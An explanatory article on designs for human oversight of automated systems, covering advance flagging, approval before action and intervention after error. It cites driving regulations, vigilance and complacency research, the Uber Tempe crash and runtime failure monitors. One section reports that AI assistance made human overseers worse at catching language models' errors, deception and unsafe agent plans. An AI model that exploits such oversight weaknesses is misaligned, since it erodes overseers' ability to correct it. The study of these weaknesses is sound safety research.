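# Flagging an AI system's limits in advance versus intervening after its errors

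## Three points at which a person can step in

Human oversight of an AI system means watching what the system does and stepping in when it goes wrong or is about to. The person who does this is the *operator*, such as a driver in a partly automated car, a clinician reading a scan that software has already marked up, a staff member who helps a robotaxi remotely, or a developer whose coding program edits files. The system's designer has to decide when the operator steps in. With *advance flagging*, the system warns the operator that it is nearing conditions it handles badly, before it has made a mistake. With *approval before action*, the operator has to accept each proposed action, regardless of the system's confidence in it. With *intervention after error*, the system continues without a warning, and the operator has to notice and repair its mistakes. The designs differ in whether the system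 or the operator has to detect a problem, and in what happens if neither does.

### One road, four stages

An automated car is travelling along a motorway at 130 km/h, towards roadworks that are missing from its map. A road crew has shifted the traffic sideways with temporary lane markings and has left the old white lines in place. Four things then happen, usually in this order:

1. The roadworks become detectable. Suppose the car's cameras can make out the first signs and cones 400 metres before the lanes shift, which at this speed is about eleven seconds away.
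2. The car passes its operating limits. Its makers built and tested it for roads with one clear set of lane markings, and where the lanes shift there are two.
3. The car errs, by following the old white line.
4. Harm follows, when the car hits a barrier or a worker.

*Operating limits* are the conditions within which designers have built a system to work and shown that it does. In driving, they are usually called the operational design domain. According to the law firm Sidley, a draft global regulation on automated driving requires a manufacturer's description of that domain to include geographic limits, road type and condition, speed limits, weather, lighting and other road users. A United Nations forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). An *edge case* is a rare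 or extreme situation at or beyond the operating limits, such as a stretch of road with two sets of lines.

The stages do not always follow this order. A car can misread a lane well inside its limits, and it can get through an edge case by luck. A system may also detect a limit only as the error occurs, too late to flag it in advance. *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), the UN Economic Commission for Europe's rules on driver assistance, requires manufacturers to document any declared limit that the system cannot detect and to justify why this does not make the car unsafe. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, consider an imagined assistant for air traffic controllers. They suggest a notification when the assistant reaches the edge of its design domain, but note that the edge could be hard to detect.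 Their alternative is to extend the domain by a safety margin around the conditions that the designers expect. Advance flagging therefore depends heavily on the methods a system has for detecting its own limits.

### Where each design falls

Advance flagging happens while the roadworks are in view and the car can still cope. UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets the procedure for cars that drive themselves on motorways. The car issues a "transition demand", asking the driver to take back control, and keeps driving in the meantime. If the driver does not respond, the request must become more insistent within four seconds. After at least ten seconds, the car begins its *fallback*, which is what a system does if nobody responds, in this case a controlled stop with the hazard lights on. The car may begin the stop sooner only if the system or the vehicle has a severe failure.

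The *time budget* is the time between the request and the moment the system can no longer cope. With 400 metres of sight it is about eleven seconds, which is enough for the ten-second rule if the driver responds. If the driver does not, a car that holds its speed for ten seconds covers 360 metres and then needs about 160 more to stop at 4 m/s², the normal maximum braking UNECE sets for such a stop, so it would have had to issue the request some 520 metres away. This estimate is rough, since the car may slow down while it waits and has to brake harder if a collision is imminent, but it helps explain why the rules treat planned and unplanned events differently. For a "planned event", one known in advance such as a motorway exit, the car has to issue its request early enough to stop before the event even if the driver never responds. For "unplanned events", which UNECE lists as including road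 construction, the car only has to issue the request on detection. If the map had shown the roadworks, the car could have treated them as planned, and the driver would have had the guarantee of a stop as well as a warning.

A person can also step in by approving an action before the system takes it. Suppose the car proposes to change lanes to get clear of the works. UNECE's driver-assistance rules allow a "driver-confirmed manoeuvre", in which the car shows a specific visual signal, gives the driver enough time to accept, and does not begin without acceptance. The driver gets this request for every such manoeuvre, safe or unsafe, so the protection does not depend on the car detecting anything unusual. But approval covers only actions that somebody has marked in advance as needing it. It would not prevent the car's error of following an old line, because the driver is not asked to approve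 line-following. Approval therefore suits separate decisions better than continuous control. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) gives the example of a warehouse system that decides to reorder goods. A person reviews the order and can change the quantity or timing before it goes ahead.

With intervention after error, the driver's work starts when the car is already following the wrong line. The driver has to notice the error, understand it and steer before harm occurs, and on a motorway there can be very little time. A watchful driver may act sooner. Herrmann describes one who sees a group of preschoolers coming towards a car that is parking itself and stops it until they have passed, although nothing has gone wrong yet and no warning has come. The design allows for such rescues but doesn't prompt the driver to make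 them, so they depend on the driver's attention.

If the driver does not respond, the outcome is different in each case. After the car flags a limit, it stops, provided it has a fallback and room to use it. If a lane change needs the driver's approval, the car does not make it. If the car has made an error, the error continues until something stops it.

Real systems combine these designs. UNECE's driver-assistance rules require all of them in one car. The car must inform the driver "with appropriate lead time" when it identifies that it is approaching a limit, some manoeuvres wait for the driver's confirmation, and the driver can override the system at any time. The driver also stays responsible throughout, and so has to watch for anything the car doesn't flag. But UNECE warns in the introduction to the rules that the better a system is, the more drivers will trust it and the less they will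 supervise it.

### Misses, false alarms and misplaced trust

A *miss* is a failure to flag a case that needed a person, and a *false alarm* is a flag on a case that did not. A car that prompts its driver to take over at every stray cone will miss few roadworks but wear the driver out, while waiting for certainty would reduce the interruptions at the risk of more misses. The operator faces the same trade-off when deciding whether to step in. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework for human oversight, treats monitoring as a signal detection task, in which the overseer gathers cues until the evidence is strong enough to justify stepping in. The overseer can therefore also miss an error or "correct" an output that was right.

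Two habits make operators more likely to miss problems. *Automation complacency* means checking a system too little when it has usually been right. After a hundred uneventful journeys, for example, a driver rarely looks up. *Automation bias* means trusting a system's output, or the absence of an alert, over other available evidence. A driver with this bias looks up and sees the orange signs, but assumes the car can handle the roadworks because it has issued no takeover request. The difference matters for design because a more noticeable display might get the complacent driver to look up but do nothing for the biased driver, who has already looked. Herrmann also points out that constantly distrusting a system that works well leads to needless checking and extra workload, and makes the joint performance of person and machine worse.

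### Two meanings of "early warning"

People use "early warning" for two kinds of alert. A hospital program may warn that a patient is likely to deteriorate in the next few hours. This is a prediction about the patient, and a program that is working exactly as designed can make it. Advance flagging is the second kind, in which a system warns that its own output may be unreliable.

An example from Herrmann shows that a system's alert may not indicate whether the system itself is reliable. Sensors in an industrial plant detect fluctuations in pressure, and an AI maintenance system recommends a new pump. Before anyone orders the repair, a person has to check whether the pump really might fail and whether the replacement is worth its cost, because such systems often give false alarms when they are new. The alert concerns the pump, not whether this plant, with these sensors, lies within the system's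 operating limits. If a sensor clogs, the system may give no alert at all, and the plant's operator cannot distinguish this from the absence of alerts when the pump is healthy. A reliability flag would have to be a separate signal, and it would call for inspecting the pump by some means other than the system. On the motorway the two kinds of warning are more closely related, since the roadworks are both a fact about the road and the reason the car will fail. Even so, a message that there are roadworks in 400 metres describes only the road, and it becomes an advance flag only if it includes a warning that the car cannot handle them.

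### Bainbridge's ironies

All three designs assume that the operator can do something useful when it is time to step in. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automation itself undermines that assumption. She wrote about process plants, with some examples from the flight deck.

Her argument begins with designers who regard the human operator as unreliable and automate as much as they can. The operator is left with an arbitrary collection of tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate, including the hardest one, taking over when automatic control fails. A takeover usually means that something is wrong with the process, so it calls for unusual actions, and the operator then needs more skill and a lighter load than average.

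By then the operator has had little practice. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while an inexperienced one sends it oscillating around the target. Bainbridge wrote that manual skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent a long time monitoring may have become inexperienced by the time they take over. Knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often. They come to understand a plant by acting on it and seeing what happens, which classroom teaching cannot replace. She also reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations of operators would not have those skills.

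Even a skilled operator needs time to form a picture of the current state of the process. Operators of manual plants would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before they took over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to take over quickly acts on minimal information.

Having the operator only monitor the system is no easier. Citing experiments on monitoring, Bainbridge held that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An automatic alarm therefore has to do the monitoring, and someone has to notice if the alarm fails. More fundamentally, if a plant has installed a computer because it makes decisions faster and on more dimensions than a person can, the person cannot check those decisions in real time and can at most judge whether they look acceptable. This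 leads to her last irony, that the most successful systems, which seldom need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

Some steps in this argument have more support than others. Bainbridge cites studies for the difference between expert and novice control and for the limits of vigilance. She cites no study for the decay of manual skill, and her point about later generations was a forecast. People still take the argument seriously. Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012), in *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?*, reviewed case studies from three domains to identify where the ironies persist.

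The argument applies most strongly to intervention after error, which requires vigilance, skill and an up-to-date picture of the situation all at once. It also applies to advance flagging. A flag solves the problem of noticing, but it doesn't restore the skill of a driver who has barely steered for months and must now take the wheel at the one place where the road has two sets of lines. More warning does help the driver form a picture of the situation, and a motorway is simpler to take in than a chemical plant, but eleven seconds is much less than a quarter of an hour.

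Bainbridge in effect argued for early flags. Automatic control can hide a fault by compensating for it, so that no trend appears until the process is beyond control. She concluded that the automatic equipment should also monitor the variables for unusual movements, and that "automatic systems should fail obviously". She thought failures that unfold within a few seconds and without prior signs need a reliable automatic response rather than a human takeover. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she argued, they should not build the plant.

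### What to measure

A fair comparison of the designs needs several measures, since a designer can easily improve one while making the others worse. The simplest is the share of errors that someone catches before they do harm. It has to cover every dangerous case, including those the system didn't flag. A trial that counts only the roadworks the car detected will make advance flagging look almost perfect.

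*Takeover time* runs from the request until the person begins deliberate control. It is mainly useful when compared with the time budget, which is the time available for taking over. For example, a takeover time of eight seconds leaves three seconds to spare if the budget is eleven seconds, but is too long if the budget is five.

Every flag, approval and hour of watching adds to the operator's workload. Bainbridge mentions a study by Ephrath in which operators performed worse with a computer's help than without it, because they still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer. Approval before action is the most prone to this problem, because it interrupts the operator even for sound proposals.

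The other measures matter because they help reduce harm. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. They expect oversight in its most demanding form to reduce the risks introduced by human intervention as well as those from the AI. A driver who grabs the wheel at a false alarm and clips the car in the next lane will appear to have responded excellently in the timing data, but has caused an accident that the automation would have avoided.

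## Why people miss errors when their job is to watch

Intervening after an error works only if the operator notices a mistake that nobody has pointed out. People often fail to do this, for three reasons that are easily confused. Attention declines during a long watch, whatever the watcher thinks of the system. People also check a system less once it has usually been right, even when they are alert. And a person who isn't acting loses track of the situation, so they can look straight at a problem without realising in time that they need to act. These causes call for different remedies. A shorter shift helps a tired operator, but not one who has concluded, perhaps on good evidence, that the system needs little checking.

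### Attention during a long watch

People who watch for rare events while little happens become less attentive over time, which psychologists call the *vigilance decrement*. Researchers have measured it in cyber intrusion detection, train operation and industrial process control. Bainbridge relied on earlier vigilance experiments for her half-hour limit on effective watching.

Drivers can lose their attention well within that half hour. Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, describe three experiments with Volvo employees on a test track. They began with 30 people, each of whom sat behind the wheel while the car drove itself behind another car, at up to 70 km/h on a rural road with no other traffic. The researchers asked the drivers to supervise, told them they could steer or brake at any time, and forbade phones. Within half an hour, every driver had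 looked away from the road for more than two seconds at a stretch. Eleven of the 30 had looked away or closed their eyes for more than eight seconds, in which a car at that speed covers over 150 metres. One gazed at the centre of the steering wheel for almost 40 seconds. Another was asleep when a stationary car appeared in the lane. (It was an inflatable dummy, and the test car braked by itself.)

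It's hard to tell how much of this was fatigue. Some drivers may have looked away because they trusted the car, which the instructions described as capable of driving itself for the whole route. There was also no comparison group that drove the route by hand. Vasta and Biondi (2025) note in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* that some earlier studies of partly automated driving found a marked increase in glances away from the road when the automation was on, while others did not.

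### Less checking of a system that is usually right

An older laboratory experiment better separates trust from time on watch. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) gave 40 people a flight simulation on a personal computer. In four 30-minute sessions, participants did a tracking task by hand and managed the fuel while an automated routine checked for system malfunctions. They had to catch any malfunctions the routine missed. The routine's reliability (the share of malfunctions it detected) stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and switched between the two levels every ten minutes for others.

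After about 20 minutes, the people whose routine had constant reliability were substantially worse at noticing its failures than the people whose routine had changing reliability. Both groups had been watching for the same length of time, so tiredness alone can't explain the difference. In another version, monitoring was the only task, and detection was very efficient whether or not the reliability changed. When people had three tasks to do, they gave less attention to the one that seemed to run well without them.

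Experienced people miss errors too. Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) studied experienced air traffic controllers in a realistic simulation, with a device that pointed out potential conflicts between aircraft several minutes ahead. When the device failed near the end, considerably fewer controllers detected the conflict than when they worked without it. This is a problem for advance flagging too, because the controllers had come to take the lack of a warning as a sign that there was no conflict.

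A similar change seems to happen on ordinary roads as people get used to a system. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body, compared adaptive cruise control, which manages speed and following distance, with Volvo's Pilot Assist, which also keeps the car in the centre of its lane. According to the institute's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*, drivers were more likely to take both hands off the wheel when using Pilot Assist than when driving manually, but not when using only cruise control. A plausible reason is that drivers using cruise control still have to steer.

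#### Is complacency a mistake?

Calling this behaviour "complacency" implies that the operator should have checked more. Moray and Inagaki dispute that, arguing that checking a reliable system less can be rational. Attention is limited, and looking at one display means not looking at something else.

Let *p* be the chance that a check reveals a failure, *L* the loss avoided by catching it, and *c* the loss from taking attention away from other work. A check is worth making if *pL* is greater than *c*. If *c* is 1 and *L* is 500, the operator should check when the chance of finding a failure is better than 1 in 500. If the chance is only 1 in 1,000, the operator should skip the check, and will sometimes miss a failure without having made a mistake. On this view, a missed failure doesn't show that the operator was complacent. To show that, an experimenter would have to work out how often the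 operator should have checked, and then show that they checked less often.

Experiments that measure only how many failures people detect can fairly be criticized for not showing whether people divided their attention sensibly. In the flight simulation, participants who moved their attention to tracking and fuel may have been doing so. One could test this by comparing the people whose routine was always reliable with those whose routine was always poor, since a rational operator would watch a poor routine much more closely.

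The argument is weaker where a single failure can kill, because *L* is then so large that a check is worthwhile even when *p* is tiny. The operator also has to know *p*, and experience gives a poor estimate of it for rare events. After a thousand uneventful kilometres, a driver knows a good deal about how the car follows a lane but almost nothing about how it responds to a mattress on the road.

Whether operators check too little or as often as is sensible affects whether they should be blamed for a missed failure, but it matters less to a designer, because the failure goes uncaught either way. If operators check too little, the design needs to allow for that. If they check as often as is sensible and still miss rare failures, the design relies on checks that it gives nobody a good reason to make.

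### Losing track of the situation

*Situation awareness* is a person's grasp of what is around them, what it means and what is likely to happen next. People who control something directly maintain this grasp because they see how the system responds to each action. *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) cites Endsley and Kiris (1995) for the link between reliable automation and a loss of situation awareness, which researchers call being "out of the loop". The paper uses definitions from Merat and colleagues, in which a driver who is steering and monitoring the road is in the loop, and one who monitors without steering is "on the loop". A driver who isn't monitoring is out of the loop, even with their hands on the wheel. Merat and colleagues regard these as points on a continuum.

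An operator who is monitoring a system may still react late. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* reports a simulator experiment on cars that steer and control their own speed while the driver supervises. Drivers began their first relevant manoeuvre significantly later with the automation than when driving manually, and came closer to a collision. Most manual drivers acted proactively. How soon people looked at a hazard differed only for one pedestrian who never became a danger, and the researchers suspect that difference was due to chance. So most of the delay seems to have come between looking and acting.

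A review, *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), concluded that drivers using these systems have worse situation awareness than in manual driving if they do something unrelated to driving. Cruise control still requires drivers to attend to the road, but a highly automated car lets them look elsewhere, and many probably will.

#### More automation, better routine work and worse recovery

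If acting keeps people aware of the situation, then the more a system does, the worse they should be at recovering when it fails. Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues tested this in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (2014), a meta-analysis of 18 experiments. They ranked systems by *degree of automation*, which is higher if a system takes over a later stage of the work or does more within a stage. The stages, in order, are gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A display that highlights an approaching aircraft is low on this scale, and a system that turns the plane by itself is high.

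Johnson (2025) summarises the result as a trade-off in which more automation can improve routine performance and reduce workload but worsens situation awareness and recovery from failures. Victor and colleagues add that the pattern held across process control, supervisory control and aviation.

A person and an automated system can perform well together even when the person monitors poorly. Suppose a person working alone misses 10 of every 100 faults, while an automated system misses 2 and its inattentive operator catches neither. Together they miss 2, far fewer than the person alone. A comparison limited to what happens after the automation fails will therefore make automation seem worse than it is. The 2 missed faults may differ from the other 98, though. If they are the edge cases that do the most damage, the worst outcomes can become more likely even as the average improves.

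Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that the trade-off carries over to complex work. They looked for it in a nuclear control-room simulator and did not find it. In a later exchange with Kaber, another automation researcher, they argued that complex technological systems differ in kind from simple ones and behave in essentially unpredictable ways. If so, a trend across laboratory experiments would not predict how operators perform in a complex setting, and designers would have to study the setting itself and build up principles from there. Their null result is a good reason not to assume that a figure from a laboratory task will hold in a control room, where crews have training, procedures and colleagues, though one null result can't overturn a pattern across 18 experiments.

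### Seeing the obstacle and not steering

The remaining Volvo experiments tested the most natural remedies: making drivers keep their eyes on the road and telling them plainly what the car cannot do. Victor and colleagues studied another 76 drivers, this time in a car that neither braked for the obstacle nor warned of it.

After half an hour of largely faultless driving, the car in front swerved and revealed either a full rubbish bag or the inflatable car. In a reanalysis of the same drives, Pipkorn and colleagues found that the obstacle first came into view about eleven seconds before the test car reached it, as the road curved over a crest. The car in front then hid it again until the test car was about 60 metres, or three seconds, away. The driver had to steer or brake to avoid a crash.

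Sixteen of the drivers had read a two-page manual before setting off. It explained that the car's sensors had limits and that the driver had to supervise continuously and remained responsible for safety. The other 60 had half an hour of training, usually in a classroom some days earlier. The trainers told them that the system did not detect objects on the road, and showed them a video of a situation in which the driver must brake or steer around an obstacle because the car will not.

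All 76 drivers also received attention reminders. A person in the back seat watched a video of the driver's face and triggered a message on the instrument panel according to set rules, for example after a single glance away of 3.4 seconds. If the driver remained inattentive, the reminders became more insistent. Half of the classroom group also had to keep their hands on the wheel. They got a message after five seconds without contact and a sound after ten.

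| Instructions | Reminders | Obstacle | Drivers | Hit the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-page manual | Eyes on the road | Bag | 16 | 5 |
| Half-hour training | Eyes on the road | Bag or inflatable car | 30 | 7 |
| Half-hour training | Eyes on the road, hands on the wheel | Bag or inflatable car | 30 | 9 |

The reminders worked as intended. None of the drivers with the manual looked away for more than eight seconds, compared with more than a third of the drivers in the earlier experiment. But 21 of the 76 drivers (28%) still hit the obstacle. The hands-on-wheel rule made no detectable difference, and seven of the nine people who crashed under it were holding the wheel. The detailed training wasn't significantly better than the manual either, although with groups this small only a large effect would have shown up.

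Experiencing an earlier failure didn't help much either. Fifteen minutes into the drive, each of the 16 people who had read the manual had been in a car that drifted slowly into the next lane, and six of them had let it drift. Five of the 16 later drove into the bag. The researchers suggest that experiencing one kind of failure may not prepare people for another, or that drivers regain their trust within 15 minutes.

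The drivers' later comments help explain the result. Of the 16 who crashed after the classroom training, 11 said they had realised too late that they needed to act. One recalled thinking, "no it might handle this". A driver from the other group had been about to steer round the bag but held back, expecting the car to do it. Several said they trusted the car so much because it had kept its lane and distance so steadily. This was weak evidence of how the car would respond to a bag, especially after a trainer had told them it wouldn't detect one, but it seems to have persuaded them more than the training did.

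Pipkorn and colleagues found that only drivers who reported high trust in the car crashed. Those who crashed rated their trust at an average of 6.2 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.8 for the others. High-trust drivers also reacted later, and some never touched the wheel. Pipkorn and colleagues also cite an earlier analysis by Gustavsson and colleagues (2018), in which 95% of those who crashed said they had expected the car to act. The researchers collected the trust ratings after the event, so drivers who had just crashed may have been looking for an explanation. Even so, the pattern fits automation bias better than inattention, because these drivers had the obstacle in front of them and put more weight on the car's apparent competence.

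Inattention still played some part, although Victor and colleagues stress that drivers crashed with their eyes on the obstacle. In the classroom group, 38% of those who crashed had glanced away during the last five seconds, compared with 7% of those who did not. Pipkorn and colleagues cite another analysis in which 70% of the drivers who crashed had paid little visual attention to the road during the preceding half hour. Looking at the obstacle just before the crash did not make up for missing how the situation developed.

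The 28% figure calls for caution. All of the participants worked for Volvo, and they knew they were in a study, with test staff in the car and no traffic in the other lanes. Some said hitting the target probably wouldn't have been dangerous. The study had no group that drove manually, so we can't know how many people would have hit a bag that appeared three seconds ahead anyway. The researchers decline to predict the rate in real traffic, but they have good support for their more modest conclusion that a system can make drivers look at the road and hold the wheel without making them understand that it is their turn to act. About 72% of the drivers avoided the obstacle, so supervision isn't futile, but it is a poor final safeguard if nothing else will stop the car.

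### The Uber crash in Tempe

Just before ten one night in March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board's report on the crash, notes that the road was dry and had street lighting. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with an experimental driving system. Uber relied on an attentive operator to step in if the system failed, and the Volvo's own emergency braking was off while that system was driving.

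Uber's system detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact and tracked her until the crash, but it never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path, according to the NTSB findings quoted in Bus & Motorcoach News' *Plenty of blame for pedestrian fatality involving experimental autonomous vehicle*. A camera inside the car recorded the operator looking away from the road for an extended period, towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. Fortune (2019) reported that she was watching a video.

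The operator had been running the car for about 19 minutes, according to the NTSB. That is short for a vigilance decrement, but close to the point at which participants in the 1993 flight simulation began to miss failures of steady automation. One crash can't establish why she looked away, and watching a video is a more serious lapse than failing to check the automation. But the case shows how a design that relies on intervention after errors can fail. The crash required the software's mistake, the operator's inattention and the absence of working emergency braking to coincide.

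Uber had made itself more dependent on one person than it needed to be. Fortune reported that the company had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one less than five months before the crash, while other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two. The Uber unit running the tests had no standalone safety division and no formal safety plan. After the crash, Uber told the NTSB that its new software would have identified the pedestrian correctly and started braking more than four seconds before the impact. If that is right, better detection would have made the operator's intervention unnecessary. The system could also have flagged its uncertainty to the operator, since it spent more than five seconds tracking something in the road that it couldn't identify, although a driver looking at a phone would have had very little time to respond.

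### Leaving one decision to the operator

Watching is hard partly because the operator has so little to do. One remedy is to require the operator's approval before the system acts. If the operator only has a veto, the system goes ahead unless they object, so an inattentive operator lets everything through. When approval is required, inattention stops the system, which is usually safer and at least reveals the lapse.

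*Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance* (2014) describes an experiment close to this comparison. Under partial automation, a computer located and identified a target, and the pilot kept final control over releasing the weapon. Under full automation, the pilot did not have that control. Partial automation worked best. Pilots responded faster on a separate monitoring task under partial automation than under full automation, and they made more tracking errors when steering under manual control than in either automated condition.

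This is encouraging but limited evidence for approval before action. A faster response doesn't prove that the pilots made better decisions about the target. Releasing a weapon is also rare and serious, so a person may give it more thought than a coding agent's fortieth request in an afternoon to run a command. An operator who approves every such request by habit is not much more involved than one who only watches.

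### People checking the answers of AI models

Most of this research concerns vehicles and control panels, but recent work has found a similar problem in people who check the output of language models. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions, in tasks that included spotting deception by an AI model and deciding whether an agent's plan was unsafe. Some people worked alone. Others had help from Anthropic's Sonnet, which offered up to three answers with reasons, or from Google's Gemini, which divided the question into smaller parts and filled in the ones it was confident about. The researchers took the most common answer from three people for each question.

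People and models were about equally good overall. Without help, people were right 62.5% of the time and Sonnet 65.3%, but they often got different questions wrong, so in principle each could have corrected many of the other's errors. Help from the models changed people's overall accuracy only slightly, to 61.7% with Sonnet and 64.5% with Gemini. The change was much larger on the questions that matter most for oversight, the ones the model got wrong:

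| | Right without help, when the model was wrong | Right with help, when the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Gemini | 36.2% | 21.8% |

People did 7.3 and 11.5 percentage points better with help on the questions the models got right. A company that measured only overall accuracy would see almost no change and could conclude that the help was harmless, even though people were correcting far fewer of the models' mistakes. Help also made people worse at judging detailed plans for unsafe actions by an agent. They judged 89.7% of the plans correctly when working alone, 81.2% with Sonnet's help and 84.9% with Gemini's.

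The researchers describe these comparisons as observational, so the results don't prove that the help caused the decline. They also judged whether the models were wrong by the answers the models gave when working alone, which weren't always the suggestions people saw. Unlike a driver who has to sit through an uneventful half hour, everyone was actively answering questions, so this is closer to automation bias than to a failure of vigilance.

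To keep people from simply deferring to Sonnet, the researchers had shown its candidate answers in random order and hidden its confidence in each. These measures made little difference when Sonnet's top answer was wrong but another candidate was right. In such cases, among people who chose a listed answer, only 11% picked the correct one on a test of spotting lies by AI models, and 16% on a test about values.

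## How an AI system can recognise that it is near its limits

Advance flagging shifts the job of noticing trouble from the operator to the system, which helps only if the system does it better. Engineers can't directly measure how close an AI system is to making a mistake, so they estimate it indirectly. They can check conditions against a written list of operating limits, read the system's confidence in its own output, measure how unfamiliar its inputs are, or train a second model on records of past failures.

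### Checking conditions against a written list

A *limit monitor* is a program that compares readings such as rainfall, visibility, speed and position with the written operating limits. It reports whether each reading is inside or outside its permitted range, or how much margin remains before the nearest limit. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) applies this method to automated trucks that drive between freight hubs. The monitor has to classify each condition correctly and then recognise from the comparison when the truck has left its limits. Developers should try to prevent such exits, but the paper treats them as inevitable in an open environment.

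A monitor that checks only current conditions detects a limit as the vehicle crosses it, which is too late to flag it in advance. With a map or a weather forecast, the monitor can also check conditions on the road ahead against the vehicle's limits. Suppose a car can't handle heavy rain, and the forecast puts a storm over the motorway 20 km away. At 130 km/h the car will reach the storm in about nine minutes, so the system can prompt the driver to take over well before then. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) describes monitors that identify approaching limits and switch a vehicle to a reduced mode before normal driving becomes unsafe. The reliability of these advance warnings depends on the accuracy of the map or forecast.

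The list can be incomplete. According to *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (2024), a specification may leave out some features of the real environment, and engineers then need extra assumptions to decide what the omission means. If the list doesn't mention smoke, for example, someone has to decide whether the car may drive through it. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) adds that the ranges of some parameters are evident, but the connections between them can be almost impossible to define beforehand. A camera might cope with a wet road and with a low sun, but not with a low sun reflected off a wet road, and a list with separate entries for rain and sun would still allow the car to drive in that combination.

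Machine learning makes this worse, because engineers often use it for tasks that nobody can fully specify. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which deals with aircraft that land by camera, points out that limits on the whole system, such as position, speed and weather, don't always match the range of data the learned component can handle. A plane could be within every written limit while approaching a runway that looks unlike any in the training images. Larwood and colleagues describe how to validate operating limits as an open research question.

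### Confidence scores and calibration

Many AI models produce a number with each output that engineers can read as confidence. An image classifier, for example, computes a score for each possible label and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. If the highest probability is below a chosen level, the system flags the case. This adds almost no computation, since the model computes the probabilities anyway.

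*Calibration* is the agreement between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. If a well-calibrated model gives 100 answers at 80% confidence, about 80 of them are correct. An overconfident model might get only 60 right. Engineers can measure this gap on cases with known answers and adjust the model's reported confidence from 80% to 60%.

To flag its likely errors, a model has to assign lower confidence to its wrong answers than to its right ones, and calibration alone doesn't ensure this. A model that is right 65% of the time and attaches 65% confidence to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but an operator can't use its scores to decide which answers to check first.

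Language models produce text in small pieces and give each piece a probability. The probability of a whole sentence therefore depends heavily on its length, which makes it a poor measure of the model's confidence. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) describes a robot planner called KnowNo that avoids this problem. Its language model writes several possible next actions, each labelled with a letter, and then chooses between the letters. The probability it gives each letter serves as its confidence in that action.

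The researchers compared this with simpler ways to find out whether the model was unsure. Prompting it to list all the actions that might be right worked worst. Prompting it to state whether it was certain worked fairly well at some success rates, but didn't let the user choose a different rate. They also put each question to the model 20 times, with different examples in the prompt, and counted how often it chose each action. In some scenarios it never chose the right action, so agreement between repeated answers doesn't show that they are correct.

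A system's confidence can also stay high when its input is degraded. In *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026) built systems that combined two sources of data, such as the text of a Reddit post and facts about its author. One version gave more weight to the source with the higher confidence. When the researchers degraded the text, this version was wrong 45% of the time, no better than a plain average of the two sources, because confidence in the degraded source stayed high. A version that also took into account how far each source had drifted from its normal data was wrong 31% of the time.

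### Distance from the training data

A distance measure estimates how much an input differs from the model's training data. It uses the input rather than the model's answer, and gives a high score to unfamiliar inputs, which researchers call *out of distribution*.

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) presents a version called FIPER for robots that learn by imitating demonstrations. A neural network *g* with fixed random weights takes the robot's observation *o*, in the compressed numerical form that the robot's software uses, and turns it into a list of numbers. The researchers train a second network, *f*, to reproduce those numbers, using only observations from successful runs. The unfamiliarity score is the distance between the two outputs, ‖*f*(*o*) − *g*(*o*)‖. It is small for observations like those *f* was trained on and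 usually larger for others. FIPER adds up the scores over a short window so that one odd camera frame doesn't set off an alarm.

Measuring distance from familiar observations can produce false alarms, because an unfamiliar situation isn't necessarily dangerous. A robot that has learned to stack red blocks may stack blue ones just as well. Römer and colleagues tested an older measure based on the distance to clusters of familiar observations, and it flagged 76% of the runs in which the robot went on to succeed.

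FIPER therefore measures both how unfamiliar the situation is and how uncertain the robot is about what to do. At each step, it samples a batch of possible movements from the robot's control model and calculates their entropy, a measure of how thinly spread they are. The distance between movements would be a misleading measure, because a robot that can pass an obstacle on the left or the right will produce two very different sets of movements, each a clear plan. Entropy stays low in that case because the samples fall into two tight groups.

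The researchers tested three simulated tasks and two real ones: folding a rope into a pretzel shape and pushing a chair. To provoke failures, they introduced changes such as different block sizes or a twisted rope.

| When FIPER raises an alarm | Failed runs flagged | Successful runs flagged | Average time of a correct alarm, as a share of the maximum run length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both scores are high | 91% | 35% | 30% |
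| Both scores are high, stricter threshold | 72% | 16% | 47% |
| Either score is high | 100% | 95% | 2% |

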